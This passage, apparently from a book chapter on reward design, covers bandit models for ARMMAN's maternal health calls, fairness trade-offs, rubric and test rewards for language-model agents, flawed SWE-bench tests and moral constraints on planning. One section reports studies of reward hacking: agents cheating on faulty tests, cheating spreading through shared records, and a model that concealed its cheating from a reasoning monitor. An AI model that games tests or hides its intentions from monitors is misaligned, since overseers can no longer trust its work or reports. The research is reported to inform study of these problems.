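In the first week, the model assigned all its calls to mothers who were not listening. By week seven, 31.2% of them were listening, compared with 13.7% of the non-listening mothers whom staff had called in order of enrolment. Part of that gap may exist because the model selected mothers who were more likely to start listening again anyway, so comparing the whole groups is the better measure.

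The p-values needed checking because standard tests assume that people's results are independent, but whether one mother gets a call depends on how the others rank. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that compares the mothers whom the system called with those it would have called in the control group. Leaving out everyone else removes noise and usually more than halves the width of the confidence interval. Applying the method to a later trial confirmed that trial's earlier conclusions.

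That later trial tested a different way of learning the probabilities, which Wang, Verma and colleagues developed in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*. The usual approach trains a neural network to predict the probabilities accurately and then computes the indices from them. But many prediction errors don't change who gets called. Halving the index of a mother who is already far below the cut-off has no effect, while a small error near the cut-off can send the call to the wrong person. Decision-focused learning instead adjusts the network to increase the total listening that the resulting calls should produce. Like the value estimates for sepsis treatment, this total is estimated from records collected under another policy, but here a randomized trial could test the result.

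The trial had 9,000 mothers in three equal groups, two of which each got 300 calls a week for six weeks. Verma and colleagues report 31% fewer engagement drops with decision-focused learning than without calls, and 10% fewer with the usual approach of estimating the probabilities first and planning afterwards. The clustered model had done much better in 2021 with that same approach. The benefit of a bandit model evidently depends a lot on how designers estimate the probabilities, or on which mothers are in the program.

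ARMMAN began using the system, called SAHELI, for its weekly call lists in April 2022. It has served more than 350,000 mothers.

### From listening to health

The charity wants healthier mothers and babies, but the model uses listening as a proxy and gives full credit for 31 seconds of one message. Earlier studies had found that women who listened regularly knew more about infant care. But listening may track health less well among women who listen because someone phoned them than among habitual listeners. Average speed similarly became a worse proxy once cars started blocking the ramp.

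Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, surveyed mothers from a trial with 60,464 participants. Calls increased listening by about 7 seconds per message over the next 12 messages. The survey did not show a clear gain in health knowledge (p = 0.13), even though, of the mothers who were called, the main analysis included only those whose listening had risen relative to others'. This selection makes a gain more likely to appear, because women who start listening more may also be more interested in their health.

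A second study, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), had 34,453 participants and clearer questions. It surveyed mothers after birth and highlighted three results from the first two of its three cohorts.

| | No call | Call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
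| Score on the baby's birth weight | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

The researchers describe all three differences as statistically significant, but the one for iron has a p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. Most of the 23 questions showed no clear difference, and chance alone would put about one of them below the threshold. The third cohort showed no significant difference. The researchers suggest that its mothers already listened so much that listening a little more had no effect. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

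The comparison also departs from the random assignment, because the group with calls included only the 3,469 mothers who had answered the health worker, out of 4,495 the system chose. The other group included everyone the system would have chosen. Women who answer calls may differ from those who don't, although both groups had to answer the later survey call.

Another problem is that the researchers treat the birth-weight score as a sign of knowledge, but only answers of 2.5 (evidently kilograms) and above counted as correct. A mother who accurately recalled a weight of 2.3 kilograms would have scored nothing. About 99% of each group said they knew the weight. The higher score might mean that fewer babies were born small, which would matter more than better recall, or it might be due to chance.

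The evidence that calls increase listening is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they improve health. The calcium result is encouraging, but fewer than a third of the mothers who got calls were still taking calcium. Verma and colleagues list tracking health behaviour as well as listening among the main lessons of the project.

### Who goes without a call

Chitra, in the invented example, is the least likely of the three to start listening again without a call. A call would more than triple her chance, but only from 2% to 7%, so she ranks last. Because she stays in the same state, she will rank last again next week. The model maximizes a total, and calling either of the other two mothers adds more to it.

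In the first week of the first trial, the model chose mothers from only four clusters, all with a good chance of responding, while calls in order of enrolment reached mothers from 20. Mate and colleagues attribute the model's success to this selectivity. They describe the chosen mothers by cluster, so it is unclear whether poorer or less educated women missed out. But the program predicts each mother's cluster partly from income and education, so a group that has responded poorly in the past can get fewer calls.

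ARMMAN's rules also affect who gets help. Because the charity discourages repeated calls to a woman whose listening hasn't changed, the deployed system calls each mother at most once. Mothers like Chitra move up the list as others drop off it, but the 2024 trial planned to call only 35% of each cohort. Another rule requires a mother to have answered at least one automated message in the previous four weeks, to check that her number still works. In that trial, removing inactive mothers left 19,970 of the 34,453 who had registered. This rule excludes a woman who has lost access to the family phone for a month, though she may need help most.

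The designers say these rules, which they agreed with the charity, make the use of scarce calls both efficient and equitable. Every mother kept receiving the automated messages. Calling women in order of enrolment, regardless of how they were likely to respond, had no detectable effect on listening, so a strictly equal rule could waste most of the calls.

Several researchers have looked for a compromise between these extremes. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues guarantee each person a minimum probability of being chosen at every step (*Planning to Fairly Allocate*). Singh, Tambe and Taneja penalize differences between the mothers selected and the whole population (*Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*).

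Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023) object in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* that equal chances of help need not lead to equal results. In their example, a diabetes program has too few blood-sugar monitors. Some patients improve quickly with one, others improve slowly, and a third group improves without one. Sharing the monitors equally would waste some on the third group. They propose judging a policy by either the lowest group outcome or the product of all the groups' outcomes.

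They illustrate the difference with two groups that share two units of help. If the first group receives b units, its outcome is 2b + 1. If the second receives b units, its outcome is 4(b + 1).

| What the planner maximizes | Units for each group | Outcomes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 and 2 | 1 and 12 | 13 |
| Product | 1 and 1 | 3 and 8 | 11 |
| Lowest outcome | 2 and 0 | 5 and 4 | 9 |

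Maximizing the lowest outcome protects the worst-off group but can direct all the help to people who barely benefit from it. Maximizing the product of the outcomes is a compromise, because doubling a small outcome counts as much as doubling a large one. In a simulated diabetes program, Killian and colleagues found policies that were three times as balanced as the standard one and kept 90% of the greatest possible gain. *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits* (Verma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similarly small loss when the system also has to learn the transition probabilities, partly using real data.

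These results suggest that the trade-off between fairness and total benefit is often smaller than it looks. But someone has to define the groups first, and a policy that balances outcomes between income brackets can still neglect women who share a phone.

### Priorities in plain language

*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets health workers type a priority in ordinary words, such as giving older mothers in a district more attention this month. Few health workers could write the reward function themselves. As in Eureka, a language model writes and revises the reward functions, but it has no separate score to show which policy is best. It therefore compares which age, income and education groups would benefit under each policy and picks the policy closest to the request.

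Behari and colleagues tested 16 requests in a simulation based on 7,668 real mothers. They scored each policy against a reward that people had written for the same request. A score of 0 means calling at random, and 1 means matching a policy trained on the human reward. Policies trained on the language model's rewards averaged 0.93, while those trained on ARMMAN's default reward of 1 point per listening mother averaged 0.57.

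Their published examples show how much can depend on the weights. Two rewards both fit a request to favour the oldest mothers, but the human reward gave listening by these mothers 21 times the weight of listening by anyone else, while one reward from the language model gave it only 1.2 times the weight. The Whittle index rises in proportion to the reward for listening. If Chitra were in the oldest group and Asha and Bina were not, a weight of 1.2 would raise her index from 0.22 to 0.26 and still leave her last, while a weight of 21 would raise it to about 4.5 and put her first.

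Vague requests caused another kind of error. In one request, the researchers used "technically challenged" to mean mothers who relied on a husband's or family's phone. The language model's first attempt also counted women who could not read and those who preferred evening calls. A later attempt counted only women who used a husband's phone and had enrolled through certain organizations. Behari and colleagues expect health experts to check who benefits before using such a policy. The researchers tested the system only in simulation and only in English.

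Requests can also conflict or have side effects. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) found that when a request named two groups, the earlier system sometimes served one and harmed the other. A request to favour low-income mothers also reduced the benefit to highly educated mothers, whom the request had not mentioned. The request "prioritize low-income and older mothers" can be read in two ways. A reward that multiplies the two conditions counts only women who are both low-income and older, so a low-income 20-year-old adds nothing to it. A reward that adds the conditions counts women in either group, and counts those in both twice.

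In the system, the language model proposes rewards but does not make the final choice. The system scores each proposal separately on every part of the request, and can include a score for leaving other groups' benefits unchanged. The user then decides whether to maximize the total, the product or the lowest of these scores. This makes the trade-off visible, though a health worker still has to understand how each option affects the women on the list.

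Later work tries to make that choice easier. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) offers decision-makers a small set of policies with different compromises between groups. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to turn planners' priorities into rewards.

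## Language model agents: experts who write tests and grading rubrics

Behari and colleagues used a language model to write rewards for another program. AI companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models themselves, for work such as fixing software, answering medical questions or arranging meetings. Developers call a language model an agent when it takes many steps to do a task and uses tools such as a web browser. Its designers still decide what it can see, what it can do and what earns a reward, but most of their expert knowledge now goes into the reward.

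### Text as the state, tools as the actions

The agent's state is the text so far, which includes its instructions, everything it has written and whatever its tools have returned. Its basic action is to write one more token, a word or part of a word. Some sequences of tokens form tool calls, which other software carries out. The policy is the language model, which gives a probability for every possible next token.

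Most of the transition function is trivial. After the model writes a token, the next state is the old text with that token added at the end. The uncertainty comes from tool calls, because a search may fail or a colleague may decline a meeting.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, compared with 3 × 10¹⁰ states for the large power plant. Designers don't have to pick state factors to reduce this number, because the model has already learned from an enormous amount of text which differences usually matter. The state also includes the agent's whole history until the text grows too long and the software cuts or summarizes it.

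However, the agent still lacks facts it has never seen. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes Calendar Gym, in which agents schedule meetings with only a limited view of other people's calendars. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task gave each calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40% when it described the same calendars in ordinary language. A designer who includes the identifiers does part of the agent's work, and in an office where people say "the design team's calendar", the success rate should be closer to 40%.

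Calendar Gym is an environment, the software that determines what an agent can observe and do during training. The designer chooses the actions mainly by choosing the tools. Suppose an agent's only tool books a half-hour meeting in one of ten calendars. With 80 half-hours in a working week, the agent has 800 possible bookings, and a designer could check what each kind does. If the tool instead runs any command on a computer, the agent has about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ possible commands of 100 characters.

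Nashed and colleagues view the action space as the less controversial choice, which fits the first agent. The second agent's list of tools is just as short but reveals almost nothing about what the agent might do, so the designer has to limit which files, accounts and websites a command can reach. This requires knowing in advance what could go wrong. Designers accept this difficulty because the general tool also lets the agent do jobs they never thought of.

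### How a rubric becomes a reward

For mathematics and software, the reward can be 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Medical advice has no such test. Many designers therefore use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as

r = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A second language model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each one. A passed test is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

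One of their rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total requirement of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly can harm him.

The table applies the weights from their experiments to two invented answers. The long answer explains everything correctly and then recommends 500 mEq. The short answer says only to give about 150 mEq, because replacing the full amount quickly is dangerous.

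| Criterion | Weight | Long answer, 500 mEq | Short answer, 150 mEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula for the total requirement | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to give only part of the total at first | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
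| Interprets the blood result behind the formula | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Warns about correcting too quickly | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | 5.3 | 4.3 (81%) | 2.6 (49%) |

The long answer recommends more than three times the reference dose and scores far higher. An answer that met every criterion would score 100%, so the highest-scoring answer possible is still a good one. But the method trains the model on its own answers, sampling 16 for each question and making those with above-average scores more likely. If the sample consisted of answers like these two, training would favour the overdose. The short answer would score higher only if the weight on the dose were above 2.7, nearly three times the weight of any other criterion.

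The wording of a criterion can also reverse its effect. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase warnings about common errors positively, so an answer earns points by avoiding the error. But the last criterion in the published rubric begins "Does not mention the risks" and goes on to name the risks of overcorrection. A judge that took this literally would award 0.9 points to an answer that left the warning out. The table uses the intended meaning.

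Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge could then give the answer containing the overdose a very low rating despite its other merits, but nobody can tell from that rating how much the dose counted.

### Training on rubrics

The researchers tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. One of their tests was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and that it covers seven themes and scores answers on five aspects of quality. Gunjal and colleagues report that clinicians wrote 48,000 criteria for it, or nearly ten per conversation. A language model, rather than the physicians, grades answers against these criteria.

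In one experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric results in this table come from the method that uses a single overall rating.

| How the model learned | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without a reward | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
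| Rubrics by a language model that saw no reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a language model that saw reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly helped, and it made little difference whether a physician or a language model wrote them, provided the language model could see a reference answer. Without reference answers, the score was 32.0% with rubrics by o3-mini and 34.2% with rubrics by GPT-4o, which was almost the same as with the physicians' rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues conclude from the worse results without reference answers that expert guidance is crucial, which is too strong because a better rubric writer made up for much of the missing expertise.

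The weights mattered less than the worked example might suggest. In another test, leaving out the labels that mark criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. In the main experiments, a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than a separate rubric for each question. Writing many specific criteria therefore seems more useful than tuning their weights, at least for raising an average score, though an average can hide a few dangerous answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but worst-case performance was still a third lower and emergencies remained a weak point.

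In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers during both training and the final test, so some of the gain on HealthBench may come from fitting this judge's biases. Multiple-choice science questions are a useful check because those biases matter little there. The relative gain over using the judge's rating alone was up to 7% in accuracy on these questions, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

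Later work has combined rubrics with tests. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes systems that use exact checks for questions with one right answer and rubrics for open-ended ones, and reports that combining them worked better than using either alone. Rubrics can also help where an exact check exists. For example, a criterion that penalizes false steps in the reasoning can catch a mathematical answer that is correct by luck.

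### The market for experts and practice environments

Companies now buy this kind of expertise at large scale. Mercor recruits specialists to write and grade tasks for AI developers. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company has a network of more than 5 million experts and that its annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026. Its valuation had doubled in about a year. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour, specialists in condensed matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120.

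Other companies build the environments where agents practise. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website for training agents often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. More elaborate environments imitate whole workplaces. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes simulated firms with their own software, support tickets, emails and chat messages. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that Plato, a smaller company that builds simulated jobs, raised $16 million in October. Mercor bought a third company, Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

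The largest developers have considered spending far more. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Investments and spending plans show what companies expect to need, but they are weak evidence that the resulting tests and rubrics are good.

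### Tests that rejected correct code

Software tests seem like the safest kind of reward because a computer can run them and no judge has to interpret anything. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of coding ability, used such tests on 500 problems from real open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix. It can't see the tests, which programmers wrote for the original human fix.

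In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 49 problems, the tests insisted on details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description.
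- In 26, the tests checked for features that the description never asked for. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, but the description covered only one of them.
- The remaining seven had other flaws.

The audit chose problems that a model often failed, so 59.4% is probably too high for the benchmark as a whole. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall rate would be 16.4%. But all 500 problems had already passed an expert review in 2024, when three software engineers independently checked each of 1,699 problems to select them.

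The original programmers wrote the test to check their own fix, so it could safely use their own function name. Someone else then made the mistake of using it to judge every possible fix, even though no programmer could infer the required name from the description. In MDP terms, the reward depended on a fact that the state did not contain.

But a model that remembered the original fix could supply the name. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, evidently from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Higher scores therefore partly reflected memory, and OpenAI stopped reporting them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Such tests would penalize correct fixes and encourage the model to guess at hidden details if a developer used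 them as a training reward.

The tests were also too lenient. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked people who maintain such projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them. At that rate, a model that scored 80% would have acceptable fixes for only about 40% of the problems. METR cautions that the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. The result therefore shows a limit of the tests more than a limit of the models.

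### Asking whether the maintainer would merge it

Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. At $120 an hour, that would cost more than $4,800 per task, or more than $720,000 in total.

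The maintainers decide which criteria are "blockers", meaning that they would refuse a change that failed one. Such a change scores 0. Any other change scores a weighted sum of the criteria it meets. If the recommended dose were a blocker in the bicarbonate rubric, the long answer would score 0 instead of 81%. In training, however, most attempts at a hard task would also score 0, just as an untrained agent riding a bicycle gets no reward if it never reaches its goal. On the 50 hardest tasks, the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 13.4%.

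A maintainer can catch faults that an ordinary test would miss. In one task, the agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the other lines directly. An ordinary test would accept this because the output is currently the same either way. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will go there. The maintainer made this fault a blocker.

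Although the task description doesn't spell out this criterion, a careful programmer could infer it from the purpose of the task, which was to handle every warning in one place. The hidden function name couldn't be inferred this way. Lu and colleagues try to avoid criteria that a careful programmer would have no way to infer. Each author has to write a valid solution that differs from the expected one, and loosen the criteria if it fails. The author also tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, and writes four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores separate them. Cognition's researchers solve some of the tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear.

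By the company's own analysis, FrontierCode had 81% fewer false positives (bad solutions that pass) than SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that designing a rubric is still subjective, because two good maintainers could disagree about which faults are blockers.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, again using the maintainer's decision as the standard. A month later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the company's comparison.

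### Cheating on tests, and how it spreads

A model can also pass a test without doing the task, which is a form of reward hacking. Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that a test that has worked for one generation of models may fail with a more capable one.

Adding a penalty for cheating may not solve the problem. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor part of the reward and trained the model heavily against it, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. Vaid also cites several studies, including one by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, that found reward hacking learned on some tasks can spread to unrelated ones.

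Vaid's 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, show that cheating can spread without further training. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, these agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The ranking of models may depend on the set-up, because Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026)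 in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

The model and the rule against cheating stayed the same throughout, while the text in front of the agent, which is its state, changed. When Vaid added one sentence telling agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, though they had seen no examples of cheating. Only 4 of 68 cheated in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence. The sentence described how the designers assign the reward, and many agents evidently treated it as permission to cheat.

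An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a rejected cheat in the shared record cheated too. Agents can still learn a method from a rejected cheat. Designers could keep rejected work out of the record, although honest agents would then lose a warning. Warnings from teammates reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

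Cheating carried over to new problems only under some conditions. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. The figure was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours without any "accepted" labels. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

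These experiments used only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they can't show how often cheating begins in ordinary work. However, faulty tests are common enough that agents will encounter them, as the SWE-bench audit found.

### Does expert knowledge matter less?

Language models support Sutton's argument for general methods over built-in human knowledge, because no one specified which facts about a calendar or a patient to put in the state. Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that models trained on many kinds of checkable task develop their own strategies, which resemble reasoning. Even the reward needs less manual work than it used to, since rubrics written by a language model worked about as well as rubrics written by physicians.

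Others argue that the need for experts is growing. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that demand for specialist knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. Mercor profits if customers believe this, but OpenAI, which pays for the experts, reached a similar conclusion from its audit. OpenAI recommends tasks that specialists write privately and trained reviewers grade, an approach it calls expensive but increasingly necessary.

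Both views fit the evidence if they concern different parts of the design. Pretraining has replaced much of the work of choosing states, while experts now use their judgment to write tests and rubrics. How long they will keep doing so depends on whether models can write good criteria for work at the limit of their own ability. *Rubrics as Rewards* doesn't answer this, because o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for a much weaker model. A company training the world's strongest model has no stronger one to write its rubrics. It may not need one if recognizing a good answer is easier than producing it, as is often the case in mathematics.

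Some criteria also depend on what a particular person wants. A model could learn from thousands of past reviews that most maintainers dislike warnings that bypass the shared function, but the people who have to maintain a particular project decide whether this is serious enough to block a change.

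## Moral rules kept apart from the reward

A reward function puts every good and harm on one scale, so enough good can make up for a harm. In the bicarbonate rubric, a clear explanation made up for an overdose. Some researchers therefore keep moral rules outside the reward and build systems that do a task as well as they can without breaking those rules. Whether this separation is necessary depends partly on what a single reward can express.

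### What a single reward assumes

Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) is that we can think of any goal as maximizing the expected total of one number, the reward, over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is true. They described a goal as preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. They proved that a reward function can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

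| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | A preference for A over B survives when each is mixed with the same chance of C |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
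| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step |

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that the designer can give each whole history a number and maximize its average. The fifth lets the designer split that number into rewards for single steps. If t is the first step and h is the rest of the history, then

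u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where u is the value of a history, r is the reward and γ(t) is a discount factor that may differ from step to step.

A limit on average harm breaks two of these conditions. Suppose a car can make a trip in only two ways. The fast drive saves 8 minutes and breaks a safety rule twice. The cautious drive saves no time and breaks no rules. The designer wants to save as much time as possible while breaking the rule at most once per trip on average. The best plan within this limit is to toss a coin before each trip to choose the drive, which on average saves 4 minutes and breaks the rule once.

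The designer prefers the coin toss to the fast drive, which exceeds the limit. If each is mixed half and half with the cautious drive, the coin toss mixture saves 2 minutes with half a breach on average, and the fast drive mixture saves 4 minutes with one breach. Both are now within the limit, so the designer prefers the fast drive mixture. This reversal violates independence. Continuity also fails, because the cautious drive ranks between the coin toss and the fast drive, but any gamble between those two exceeds the limit and so ranks below the cautious drive.

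A designer might try to replace the limit with a penalty of λ minutes per breach. The fast drive then scores 8 − 2λ, the coin toss 4 − λ and the cautious drive 0. The fast drive scores highest when λ is below 4, and the cautious drive when λ is above 4. All three tie at exactly 4, so no penalty makes the coin toss the only best plan.

Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists constraints, risk aversion and several other objectives as hard to express in an ordinary MDP.

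### A fair plan that no reward can express

Other goals fail because the state leaves something out. Suppose the power plant faces a shortage every morning and every evening, and must cut off either East or West each time. The designer wants whichever neighbourhood loses power in the morning to keep it in the evening. The two fair policies are East then West and West then East. The other two cut off the same neighbourhood twice.

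If both fair policies are optimal, then cutting off East and cutting off West must each be an optimal choice in the morning, and also in the evening. Any combination of these choices is therefore optimal, including cutting off East twice or West twice. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this for two states with two actions each.

The arithmetic leads to the same result. Write m for the morning rewards and e for the discounted evening rewards. The two fair policies have a combined score of

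(m_East + e_West) + (m_West + e_East)

and the two unfair policies have a combined score of

(m_East + e_East) + (m_West + e_West)

These are the same four numbers. The fair policies can't both beat the unfair ones, whatever the designer chooses.

Abel and colleagues also describe a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, but may use any of the four. If the state contains only the robot's position, no reward makes exactly those four policies optimal. They then drew random sets of acceptable policies for small problems, and in nearly every setting they tried, rewards could express only some of the sets. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the list of acceptable policies.

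The result matters less if the designer needs only one acceptable policy. A reward can easily favour cutting off East in the morning and West in the evening. But then East is cut off on every cold morning, and the designer may have wanted to leave the order open to avoid that.

Adding memory to the state solves the problem. The designer splits "evening" into two states, "evening after cutting off East" and "evening after cutting off West", and subtracts a point for cutting off the same neighbourhood twice. Both fair policies now score 0 and both unfair ones score −1. Bowling and colleagues trace the original failure to the fifth condition, because the value of an evening choice depended on what happened that morning. They credit a follow-up, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), with a simple procedure for adding the missing memory.

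Memory adds few states in this example but can add many in others. For ten neighbourhoods, recording the number of recent outages in each, from zero to five, multiplies the number of states by 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

Memory would also let a reward enforce a limit on breaches in every trip. The state would count the breaches, and the second would carry a prohibitive penalty. Memory can't help a reward enforce an average limit, because counting the breaches on one trip doesn't change the arithmetic of the penalty.

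### Whether values can be compared

Completeness raises an older problem, which adding state factors can't solve. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, connect it to the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on whether values can be compared. Chang points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. There may be no such respect in which to compare happiness and justice. Abel and colleagues conclude that writing a reward function for a goal rules out incomparable values in that goal.

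Philosophers have a test for whether two options are equally good or can't be compared. Suppose a designer can't say whether a cheaper electricity plan or a fairer one is better. If the two were equally good, cutting the cheaper plan's price by another cent would make it the better one. If the designer still can't choose after the cut, the plans were not equally good. A reward function can't represent options that can't be compared, because it gives each option a number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

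Utilitarians defend a common scale. Jeremy Bentham, for example, judged actions by the pleasure and pain they cause. A common scale also helps officials notice waste. If a city spends $1 million to prevent a death on the roads and $20 million to prevent a death from power cuts, it would save more lives by moving money from the second programme to the first. This is hard to see when officials refuse to set a price for a life.

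This argument is strong when the same good is at stake in both places, as lives are here, but it doesn't establish how many lives a fairer distribution is worth. Writing a reward function sets a rate of exchange between lives and fairness for every future night, while an operator who has to cut off one neighbourhood tonight can choose one without committing to such a rate.

### Planning under a moral constraint

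Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, separate the task from the moral rule. They keep ethics out of the reward for two reasons. A small change to the reward can change behaviour greatly, and putting ethics in the reward forces designers to convert between things that may have no common measure.

Their designer builds an ordinary MDP for the task, and then a test ρ that classifies each policy as moral or immoral. The planner solves

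maximize V^π, subject to ρ(π)

where V^π is the value of policy π for the task. They offer three versions of the test, each a deliberately simplified form of an ethical theory.

| Version | Theory behind it | A policy passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | Divine command theory | None of its actions has any chance of leading to a forbidden state |
| Duties | Prima facie duties | Its expected total penalty for neglected duties is within a set tolerance |
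| Exemplars | Virtue ethics | In every state, it takes an action that a moral exemplar took in that state |

The planner works with the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. All three tests are linear in these numbers, so the planner can use standard linear programming to find the best policy that passes them, instead of checking policies one at a time.

Because the rule is part of the planning, the system can prepare for it, which ACAS X can't do for its altitude limit. Svegliato and colleagues find the same shortcoming in "ethical governors", which check only the next action.

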